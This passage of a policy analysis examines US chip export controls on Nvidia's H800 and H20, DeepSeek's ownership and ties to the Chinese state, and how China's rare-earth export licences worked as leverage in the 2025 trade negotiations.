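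Nvidia could sell the H800s to China because Washington made a mistake in writing the 2022 rules. Officials told Allen they had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip just under the limits. Instead, Nvidia modified chips it already had. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed the links between chips without reducing their processing power. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those 12 months exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after the gap had closed, so V3 and R1 were mainly tests of the 2022 rules.

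The evidence therefore favours the view that the controls work with a delay. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money, and he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits the same pattern, though K3's high scores show that limited computing power had not kept Chinese laboratories far behind the frontier.

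Amodei's case for the controls depended on the number of chips AI would need. He expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need millions, costing tens of billions of dollars, and thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Allen was more worried about Chinese production. His sources said that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, expected to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, which he thought unlikely, it could make millions of them a year. The controls may therefore have been effective only from the time Chinese laboratories ran short of older American chips until they could buy enough Chinese ones.

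The delay argument is also difficult to disprove. Its defenders can attribute almost any Chinese success to chips that arrived before Washington closed the latest gap in its export controls. A fair test would need several years without new American chips reaching China, and no such period followed R1, because Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025.

### Why did Washington restrict the H20?

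On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it might be unable to use. According to the company, officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention DeepSeek.

R1 still gave Washington a good reason to worry about the H20. The chip suits inference, and reasoning models need a lot of inference to run. Training them with reinforcement learning also takes a lot, because the model has to write many answers to each practice question. The H20 had looked like an acceptable product for a less important task, but now it looked useful for both building and running models like R1.

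Advocates of tighter controls said as much. Amodei called for a ban on the H20 in his January essay, and in April the House committee named the chip as one that Washington should add to the controls. But the committee's report can't have prompted the decision, because it came out on 16 April, a week after the government notified Nvidia. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, covered the report and the new restrictions together, which could wrongly suggest that one led to the other. The committee's chairman and senior Democrat had written to the administration about DeepSeek and chip smuggling in January, so their views could have reached officials before the decision.

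The H20 restriction may have had other causes. The Bureau of Industry and Security had closed the H800 gap in 2023, before any alarm over DeepSeek, and the H20 was Nvidia's next attempt to stay under the limits, so restricting it would have continued that policy. The trade war was also escalating. Beijing had announced its rare-earth controls on 4 April, and Trump raised tariffs on China sharply on the day the government notified Nvidia. Officials may have wanted to put pressure on Beijing, or to have a restriction they could later lift.

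R1 probably made the H20 restriction more likely or brought it forward. The mechanism was plausible, prominent people made the argument in public, and the decision came 11 weeks after R1's release. But the evidence doesn't show that Washington would have left the H20 unrestricted without R1, and no official statement links R1 to the restriction. If R1 contributed, its first effect on chip policy was to tighten controls, which Beijing did not want. In the earlier model's terms, it raised C, what Washington would lose by dropping a control, because a capable Chinese laboratory could do more with each chip it bought.

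### Did DeepSeek act for the Chinese state?

DeepSeek appears from its ownership records to be a private company. The House committee found that a partnership in Ningbo formally owned 99% of DeepSeek and that Liang controlled it through a majority stake. High-Flyer, the quantitative trading firm he also founded, supplied $420 million and shared a cluster of 10,000 A100s. Allen attributes DeepSeek's skill in saving computing power to High-Flyer, since trading firms often run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster.

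The committee's evidence of state control is much weaker. It noted that DeepSeek worked in a subsidised innovation zone in Hangzhou and that Liang had studied under a professor whose research had military uses, but neither fact shows that officials directed the company. Outside researchers had also found code on DeepSeek's login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. The committee acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data went to China Mobile.

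Some public statements by the House Select Committee on the CCP went further than its report. The report cited a finding that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said this happened in more than 85% of all DeepSeek's responses. The committee's newsletter the following week, *The Select* (2025), added that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes write code. That may be true, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so military use doesn't establish that DeepSeek works for the military.

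The Chinese government took an interest in the company. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, and on 17 February he and other entrepreneurs met President Xi Jinping. Press reports in March described new limits on foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek had finished R1 before any of this, so these events are better evidence that officials embraced a successful company than that they planned its success. The committee also cited research by the analytics firm Graphika, which found that accounts affiliated with China had promoted the model after its release.

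Chinese law lets officials demand user data from DeepSeek and require its chatbot to follow political rules, whoever owns the company. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled", but its main argument was that the government could compel the company to cooperate. Amodei did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. He thought they seemed to be curious people who wanted to make useful technology, but he called them "beholden" to an authoritarian government. There is no evidence that Beijing ordered the release of R1, but its power to compel DeepSeek would matter if it later told the company to keep its best models private or withhold them from foreign customers.

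Even proof of such an order would not turn R1 into leverage, because Beijing attached no demand or offer to the release. R1 influenced American policy by changing what people in Washington believed about China's abilities, and Beijing could not control the conclusions they drew. Some wanted fewer chip restrictions, others wanted more, and OpenAI wanted fewer state laws. People raised the same concern about China's progress again in 2026, this time to argue against slowing AI development.

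R1 could still have helped Beijing's bargaining position indirectly, because an American threat to withhold chips puts less pressure on China if its laboratories can build good models with fewer of them. Liang's complaint about the embargo suggests that this effect was limited.

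## How do China's rare-earth controls work, and what do they reach?

Beijing can withhold rare-earth magnets, which it can't do with DeepSeek's R1. How much that worries a foreign government depends on whether its companies can buy the same magnets elsewhere and on which goods Chinese law covers.

### From ore to magnet

The strongest permanent magnets are alloys of neodymium, iron and boron, usually with some praseodymium and, for heat resistance, a little dysprosium or terbium. Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

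Magnet production starts at a mine, where workers crush the ore and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and separates the rare earths into individual oxide powders. Another plant converts the oxides into metal. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, grinds the alloy into powder, presses it into shape in a magnetic field and heats it until it fuses. A manufacturer, often in another country, then puts the magnet into a motor.

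Most of the shares below come from the IEA. The figure for all mining comes from *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. The figure for heavy rare earths is an estimate by the consultancy CRU, cited in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha.

| Stage | China's share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% | 2025 |
| Mining, rare earths used in magnets | 60% | 2024 |
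| Refining, rare earths used in magnets | 91% | 2024 |
| Separation capacity, heavy rare earths | about 99% | 2026 |
| Making sintered permanent magnets | 94% | 2024 |

Separating rare earths takes many steps because each pass through a solvent changes the proportions of two neighbouring elements only slightly. If each pass multiplies the ratio of the wanted element to its neighbour by 1.5, it takes about 17 passes to get from equal amounts to 1,000 to 1. If the factor is only 1.1, it takes about 73. A real plant has to separate many elements at once, and the IEA says the knowledge that companies outside China lack includes data on how these elements behave during separation.

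A country can therefore have a large mine and still depend on China, and a new mine does not reduce that dependence if its ore goes to a Chinese refinery. In 2024, by Johnston's estimates, the United States mined 45,500 tons of rare earths and exported 37,500 tons of ore and compounds, but made only 4,300 tons of compounds and metals.

For heavy rare earths, mining is a constraint too. The geologist Peter Cook told S&P Global that southern China has clay deposits that are cheap to mine and rich in dysprosium and terbium. Myanmar and China together mine about 83% of the heavy rare earths used in magnets, according to IEA data cited by S&P Global, and Myanmar's ore has long gone to China for processing. American ore contains very little of some of these elements. Yttrium makes up about 0.12% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass in California (Johnston 2026, *Yttrium*). At that concentration,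 all American output in 2025 would have contained about 60 tons of yttrium, while American companies used roughly 300 tons.

Rare earths cost little compared with the products that need them. The IEA calculates that tripling their prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. A carmaker loses far more if it can't get magnets and has to stop an assembly line.

### The April 2025 licences

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) introduced the controls on 4 April 2025, effective the same day. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exporters need a licence to send any of them abroad as metals, alloys, oxides, compounds or sputtering targets, which chipmakers use to deposit thin films. The controls also cover samarium-cobalt magnets, and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium.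 They apply to every destination, including countries that had no part in the trade war.

Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the control list, so magnets that contain none of the heavier elements can be exported without a licence. MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products made from controlled magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A Chinese factory can therefore export some finished goods without a licence, while a foreign competitor would need one to obtain the magnets for the same goods. This gives manufacturers a reason to move assembly to China.

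Applications under the announcement follow China's general regulations on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Applicants must submit the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents identifying the end user and intended use. The ministry then has 45 working days to decide. At the port, the exporter must declare whether the goods are controlled, and customs holds the goods while it questions a doubtful declaration.

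China's licensing rules can stop trade without an official ban. Suppose a factory holds six weeks' supply of magnets and its supplier waits nine weeks for a licence. The factory loses three weeks of production even though the ministry approved the application on time. Officials can also approve one customer and leave another waiting, and the company left waiting has no refusal to challenge.

Exports of the listed elements and magnets fell sharply in April and May 2025, then recovered as MOFCOM granted licences. The ministry later began issuing general licences to selected exporters, though the April controls remained in force. Yttrium exports did not recover in the same way. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months before the controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2026). It shipped about 60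 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, then none in May or June.

These figures don't show that Beijing ordered each stoppage. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers with licences still hesitated to ship because they feared a buyer might pass the goods to a prohibited user. The effect on an American buyer is the same either way, and the uncertainty helps Beijing by letting it deny having cut anyone off.

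### The October 2025 notices

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced a much wider set of controls.

| Notice | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 55 | industrial diamonds and other superhard materials |
| 56 | equipment and chemicals for processing rare earths |
| 57 | holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium |
| 58 | high-performance lithium batteries, battery materials and graphite anodes |
| 61 | certain foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths or technology |
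| 62 | technology for mining, separating and recycling rare earths and making magnets |

Beijing suspended all six in November 2025 under its trade truce with Washington. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

Several of the notices would have made China harder to replace. According to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), magnet makers had been turning to holmium in place of elements restricted in April. Notice 57 would have controlled holmium too. Notice 56 includes the solvents that separation plants use. Under Notice 62, teaching, consulting or hiring could count as exporting technology, so a Chinese engineer might need a licence to help a foreign refinery.

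MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) reaches furthest, because it applies to trade between other countries. From 1 December 2025, it would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing such magnets if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. The licence requirement also covered listed items made abroad with rare-earth technology. Pillsbury takes this to mean any use of Chinese technology, but in the translation from Georgetown University's CSET, the clause covers only items that also contain Chinese rare earths. The requirement to get a licence before re-exporting listed items made in China took effect immediately.

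MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, for companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials used to make these chips. It would also review applications case by case if the goods were for research on AI with potential military uses.

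The 14-nanometre limit covers every leading AI processor. The 256-layer limit applies to the flash memory in storage drives but not to high-bandwidth memory, which stacks far fewer layers. Case-by-case review is less severe than a presumption of refusal, but it would show Chinese officials which factories depend on which materials, much like the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the review applied to every item under Chinese export control, but the notice is ambiguous on this point.

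### When would a foreign-made motor need a licence?

Suppose a Japanese company makes motors for the robots that move silicon wafers around a chip factory, and sells the motors to a Dutch machine builder. The magnets in each motor contain 4 grams of Chinese dysprosium. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) puts the average price of dysprosium oxide in 2025 at $239 a kilogram, which makes the 4 grams worth $0.96. The other figures in the table are invented, except that the last column follows the IEA's finding that heavy rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026.

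| Item | Price | Dysprosium | Share of value | Share at five times the dysprosium price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets for one motor | $20 | 4 g | 4.8% | 24% |
| Standard motor | $600 | 4 g | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Precision motor | $1,200 | 4 g | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Machine with 100 motors | $5 million | 400 g | 0.002% | 0.01% |

Under Notice 61, the Japanese company would need a Chinese licence to export the magnets or the standard motor. It would need one for the precision motor only at the higher dysprosium price. A shortage that raised prices would therefore bring more goods under the rule, and the notice doesn't specify which price to use. An expensive machine would usually fall below the 0.1% threshold. The $5 million machine would have to contain about 21 kilograms of dysprosium to reach it.

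If the Dutch company's machines made 14-nanometre chips, MOFCOM would review the licence application for the motors individually. With Notice 61 suspended, the Japanese company can sell its motors freely, but its Chinese supplier still needs a licence to export the dysprosium. Because the application for that licence names the end user, MOFCOM can still influence who receives the motors.

### How the rule compares with American controls

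Notice 61 closely follows American law, as Geopolitechs shows by comparing the notice's clauses with the US export regulations. MOFCOM defended such controls as common international practice, in answers carried by the metals-market publisher SMM. The American rules also set a threshold for foreign goods with controlled American content. That content must usually exceed 25% of the goods' value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries, though some sensitive goods have no minimum.

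The foreign direct product rule, which Washington used against Huawei in 2020, depends instead on how a product was made. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology or equipment can need an American licence even if it contains no American parts.

China's version has a much lower content threshold and applies to exports to any country outside China, whereas the American rule generally depends on who is buying or where the goods are going. But China's list is far shorter, and although it includes parts that contain magnets, it doesn't include chips. A chip doesn't appear to need a licence just because its maker used a controlled sputtering target, although Mayer Brown (2025) took the rule to also cover parts containing targets. The ownership test resembles the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued in September 2025 to extend US restrictions to firms at least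 half owned by listed ones.

Nobody knows how well China could have enforced Notice 61, because Beijing suspended it before its rules on foreign-made goods took effect. But its legal basis remains, which CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* traces to Article 49 of the dual-use regulations. That article lets MOFCOM control transfers of Chinese goods between foreign companies. According to the Rhodium Group, a research firm, MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese firms in February 2026 and also restricted foreign entities.

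### The December 2024 ban and other minerals

Beijing had already targeted the United States with Notice 46, which from 3 December 2024 prohibited in principle the export of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers and tightened checks on graphite. The ban was retaliation for new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony.

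MOFCOM suspended the ban in Notice 46 in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Another part of the notice still forbids exports of any dual-use item to the US military or for its use. Notice 10 also remains in force, and has required licences for certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products since February 2025.

The ban did not prohibit Europeans from buying gallium, yet by November 2026 gallium cost about 12 times as much outside China as inside. Ordinary licensing was probably limiting supply to countries the ban did not cover.

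### Which AI hardware runs short?

The clearest shortage is of yttrium. Chipmakers use etching machines to cut patterns into silicon wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also wears away the inside of the machine, and loose particles can ruin the chips. Toolmakers coat some parts with yttrium oxide to slow the wear.

China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan, where companies make many of these coatings, fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026. In November 2026 the price was about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. That 125-fold gap partly reflects how little is traded. An Argus analyst quoted in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) called the market thin and said nobody had a clear view of how much remained in warehouses.

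So far the shortage has hurt suppliers more than chip factories. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku had too little yttrium to export its coating materials, but AGC, which uses yttrium in coatings for chipmaking equipment, reported no disruption, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026). The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in the autumn that its production was unaffected. In an earlier Reuters report by Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, the head of a small American chip company expected slower production and higher costs, but not immediate shutdowns. Large stocks may only be delaying worse effects.

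The effect of scandium controls on AI is harder to assess. American chipmakers had trouble getting new scandium licences in early 2026, and one US official told Reuters that the chip industry seemed to be the target. World consumption of scandium oxide is only about 60 tons a year, according to USGS's *Scandium* (2026), so a few delayed shipments matter. But the main concern was radio chips for 5G phones and base stations, which AI data centres don't depend on. Scandium is also used in some advanced chip processing and packaging, where a shortage could affect AI processors more directly.

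Elsewhere, prices have risen without a documented shortage. Erbium amplifies light in long fibre-optic links, including those between data centres. Its price rose by 50% in Europe and more than 40% in China between early June and early August 2026. China's controls on erbium were suspended at the time, and the price rose inside China too, so buyers were probably stockpiling in case Beijing restored the controls. Tungsten is needed for a gas used in chipmaking. *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) reported that the gas was still available in July 2026 but warned that approving a new supply takes 18 to 24 months.

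Controls on rare-earth magnets could affect AI through the motors in chip factories. As a precaution, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, has asked suppliers about motors without rare earths, according to The Standard's *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say*. The talks were at an early stage. In data centres, neodymium magnets move the reading arms of hard drives and are used in the motors of some cooling fans and pumps. The IEA counts data centres among the exposed sectors, but its estimates are of possible losses. Many of these magnets may fall outside the April controls if they contain no dysprosium or terbium.

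Less obviously, the controls could also affect data centres' power supply. Some of the efficient converters that supply power to servers contain gallium, and yttrium coatings protect the blades of the gas turbines that generate electricity for some data centres. Two North American coating companies had to pause production in early 2026 because they lacked yttrium. A shortage at turbine makers could delay new data centres even if there were enough chips, but the turbine maker Mitsubishi Heavy told Reuters in the earlier report that it had no problems.

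### Cars, weapons and AI

Carmakers had the best-documented losses. In 2025 some plants in the United States and Europe cut production or closed temporarily because they could not get magnets, and the shortage disrupted work at Ford, according to The Business Times' *Trump’s minerals push has yet to loosen China’s grip*. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion in cars. These figures measure the value of output that depends on the materials, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

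Chinese law restricts exports for weapons more tightly than exports for cars, since Notice 46 bans sales to the US military outright. Experts told S&P Global that licensing still limited supplies to American and allied military users. The damage is hard to judge because governments and defence companies rarely disclose their stocks. 王 cites a Reuters report of May 2026 that one large American company that does both military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it lacked Chinese licences.

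There is no record of a comparable loss in AI. Nvidia's sales still grew rapidly in the year after the April controls began, so a shortage of rare earths can't have held back AI chips much. That does not weaken Beijing's leverage over AI policy, because Beijing can ask for a concession on chips in return for magnets that carmakers need.

Beijing also has a reason to spare the chip industry, because Chinese factories buy foreign equipment and materials. Mitsui Kinzoku had opened an office in Shenyang to sell its yttrium coating materials to Chinese customers, and warned that the shortage might force it to close. China's exports of rare earths and related products to Japan fell 43.8% in the year to June 2026, while exports to the Netherlands, a major supplier of chipmaking machines to China, more than doubled.

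## What did Washington concede between April and August 2025?

Between May and August 2025 the US government cut its tariffs on Chinese goods, withdrew new controls on chip-design software and aircraft engines, and promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. There is good evidence that it withdrew the software and engine controls in exchange for rare earths. It is less clear whether the H20 promise was part of that exchange, because American officials contradicted one another about it and Nvidia had spent months lobbying for the same decision.

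### From the April tariffs to the Geneva truce

MOFCOM introduced its rare-earth licences two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on 2 April. Trump then raised the main tariff on Chinese goods to 84% on 8 April and 125% a day later (China Daily, 2025). A separate 20% tariff over the fentanyl trade brought the total to 145%. Beijing raised its own tariffs on American goods to 125%.

The licences soon left carmakers short of magnets. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of rare-earth materials, according to Fortune (2025), and in mid-June its chief executive, Jim Farley, said supplies were still arriving "day to day". The closure may have cost Ford less than it seems, since Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reported that the company had brought forward a week of planned downtime. In Japan, Suzuki stopped making its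 Swift car because of the shortage.

Washington knew about the minerals shortage before it negotiated. On 7 May an Indiana congressman told a House hearing that the shortage had shut the Ford plant. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva that weekend, and on 12 May the two governments published their terms. Each would cut its main tariff from 125% to 10% for 90 days, while the fentanyl tariff stayed, according to the law firm Fredrikson. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva*, did not mention rare earths.

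The tariff cut is hard to attribute to magnets in particular. Both governments cut tariffs by the same amount, and tariffs of 125% were damaging trade in both directions, so each would have had a reason to cut them even if magnets had been plentiful.

The next dispute was over whether the promise about countermeasures covered the rare-earth licences. Washington thought it did, but the licences applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that they were not aimed at the United States. On 14 May MOFCOM suspended its April measures against named American companies, according to the law firm White & Case, but the licensing system stayed in place.

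### The quarrel over slow licences

China's magnet exports to the United States fell to a low of 46 tons in May, the month of the truce, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). On 30 May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that China was continuing to "slow down and choke off" supplies of magnets and critical minerals.

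Beijing's own complaint was about guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 May, a day after the Geneva terms came out. It warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking American export law. CSIS's *London Calling* lists the guidance among the causes of the breakdown that followed, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says it prompted Beijing to restrict rare-earth licences. The guidance can't have started the shortage, because Ford's plant had already closed. But if it prolonged the shortage, Beijing was using its rare-earth controls, within weeks of introducing them, to punish a decision about AI chips.

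Washington responded in late May with new restrictions of its own.

| Product | What Washington did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | required a licence for every customer in China | requirement withdrawn on 2 July |
| Engines for Chinese airliners | suspended existing export licences | suspension lifted after the London talks |
| Ethane, used to make plastics | required licences, then gave notice that it would refuse 2.2 million barrels | tankers could load in late June; requirement withdrawn on 2 July |

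The software was the only item on the list that directly affected AI. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) programs to lay out the circuits and check them for errors. The three leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens in Germany. Chinese companies that design AI chips, such as Huawei, need EDA software.

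The Bureau imposed the software controls through "is informed" letters, which tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had restricted the H20 the same way in April. Such letters had usually named particular customers or destinations of concern, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), but these treated all of China as a risk. Chinese customers could keep using programs they had already installed, but without updates or patches. The harm to them would therefore have built up slowly, while American car plants were already running out of magnets.

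The letters cited an unacceptable risk that the Chinese military would use the software as the reason for the requirement. But two people familiar with the decision told the New York Times that the suspensions were a response to China's mineral restrictions, according to AIAA's *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China* (2025). Later events support the second explanation. The Bureau withdrew the letters about five weeks after sending them, without claiming that the military risk had changed.

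### The London exchange

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June and agreed to send negotiators to London the following week. On 11 June Trump announced that China would supply "full magnets, and any necessary rare earths", and that the United States would in return provide what it had agreed to.

Neither side trusted the other to go first. In an interview published on 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would "take down our countermeasures" once China delivered rare earths. *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent* (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025) lists those countermeasures as the curbs on ethane, chip software and jet engines. That week the Commerce Department had let energy companies load ethane onto tankers and sail to China, but not unload it there without further permission. On 27 June, MOFCOM also announced that it would approve eligible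 export applications, but only if Washington lifted certain restrictions, according to Caixin Global (2025).

The Bureau withdrew its letters on software and ethane on 2 July, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported from the companies' filings. GE Aerospace could resume shipping engines for two Chinese airliners.

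Magnet shipments to the United States reached 619 tons in July, more than 13 times the May figure. Bloomberg reported a 76% increase from June, which implies about 350 tons that month. Most of the recovery in tonnage therefore began before Washington lifted its curbs, the order Lutnick's terms required. The totals include magnets that need no licence, so they are a better measure of the pressure on American factories than of MOFCOM's decisions.

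The case for an exchange is strong. Both governments publicly described one, the dates fit, and no other explanation accounts for Washington dropping several unrelated restrictions together. Lobbying by software companies that wanted their Chinese sales back would not explain why Washington also dropped its restrictions on engines and ethane.

Beijing gained less than the list suggests. Washington had imposed these curbs in May to have something to trade, so lifting them only restored its policy of early April. In the earlier model, C was low from the start because officials had accepted unrestricted software sales until a few weeks before. Beijing still gained somewhat more than Washington, because Washington withdrew its licence requirements altogether, while MOFCOM kept its own and promised only to approve eligible applications.

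### Did Washington trade the H20 for magnets?

Nvidia announced on 14 July that the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China. AMD expected to resume sales of a similar chip, the MI308. Lutnick told Reuters the next day, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reports that he also said on CNBC that American negotiators had promised the Chinese that sales would resume.

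Only Lutnick described the decision to lift the H20 restriction as a term of the magnet deal, but two other officials partly supported him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks, called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in Geneva and London. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the decision was part of the overall trade negotiation. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Bessent whether it was a direct exchange, he would say only that it was "all part of a mosaic".

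The same officials had said something different in June. Bessent told a Senate subcommittee on 11 June, just after the London talks, that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025) reports that he cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was tightening controls. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that Washington might relax some chip controls for China, but he ruled out doing so for the H20, according to the technology site Wccftech. Lutnick also did not include the H20 among the countermeasures he described in his interview later that month. According to Rhodium Group, officials did not describe the April ban as a bargaining chip until July.

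The negotiators may have made a promise despite these June statements. Bessent had a reason to hide one from senators who opposed it, and a senior official had said on 9 June that Washington would lift controls on certain chips in return for rare earths. But if the H20 was in the deal from the start, Bessent misled the Senate.

MOFCOM gave a third account on 18 July. In the translation by Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), the ministry said that in early July Washington had lifted the restrictions discussed in London. It added that the United States had "taken the initiative" to approve the H20. Trivium China's *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025) takes this to mean that Washington had acted unilaterally.

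MOFCOM's denial deserves some weight because it fits the June statements, and because a government that had won the H20 through pressure might be expected to claim the credit. But the denial was also convenient for Beijing. If China had not asked for the H20, it owed nothing in return and could keep asking for more. In the same statement, MOFCOM urged Washington to remove other restrictions and objected to the Huawei guidance.

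Lutnick's admission has a similar problem. It was embarrassing, but the administration could use it as a defence against a worse accusation. By 15 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren had said the administration was appeasing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in April. If the United States had received magnets in return for the H20, the decision was at least a bargain for the country rather than a favour to one company.

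### Nvidia's lobbying

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, four days before Nvidia's announcement. Two people familiar with the meeting told the New York Times that he had pressed Trump to restart sales of the chip, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. The London talks had ended about five weeks before the announcement, so on timing alone, Huang's visit is a better explanation than the talks.

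Huang's argument, which did not depend on rare earths, was that Chinese developers would buy from Huawei if they couldn't buy from Nvidia, and that Huawei would use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. He claimed that American controls had already cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in its last financial year, 13% of its total, and it expected the April restriction to cost it $15 billion, Malay Mail reported.

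Officials adopted most of this argument. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Sacks called the H20 heavily outdated, and Bessent said Washington could approve it because Huawei already had an equivalent. Rhodium Group describes this as a shift from a "freeze-in-place" policy, which fixes the level of chip China may buy, to a "sliding scale" that rises as Chinese chips improve. Under a sliding scale, Washington would have relaxed the H20 restriction sooner or later, even without pressure from Beijing.

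The argument is weak because it compares one chip with another and ignores how many Huawei could make. Rhodium Group cites an internal US government estimate that Huawei could produce 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, although other estimates reached 700,000 or more. Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million of its newest Blackwell chips by July. China was short of computing power for inference, the H20's main use, so Nvidia's sales would have added to Huawei's output more than they replaced it. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that a million H20s could greatly narrow the American lead in AI or even end it. The argument could still have persuaded the president, and whether it did is what matters here.

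Lobbying had not been enough in April, when Huang's first attempt failed or, at best, worked briefly. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported on 9 April that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip, but the government told Nvidia that same day that it would need a licence.

The magnet shortage came between that failure and Huang's success in July, which partly supports Lutnick's account. But Huang had also improved his position. He travelled with Trump and testified before Congress, and Business Standard reports that he allied himself with Sacks. The trade war had also cooled, so Trump had less reason to use export restrictions to pressure Beijing.

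Huang's lobbying and the magnet shortage may both have contributed to the reversal. Huang's argument reduced what Trump thought he would lose by allowing the H20, and the shortage increased what he might lose by refusing. The evidence for the lobbying is more direct, because several accounts describe the meeting, the decision followed within days, and the *Financial Times* attributed the reversal to Huang. Nobody has produced a text of the London agreement that mentions the chip. Trump might have kept the restriction if China had not restricted magnet exports, but the public record does not establish this.

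### The 15% share

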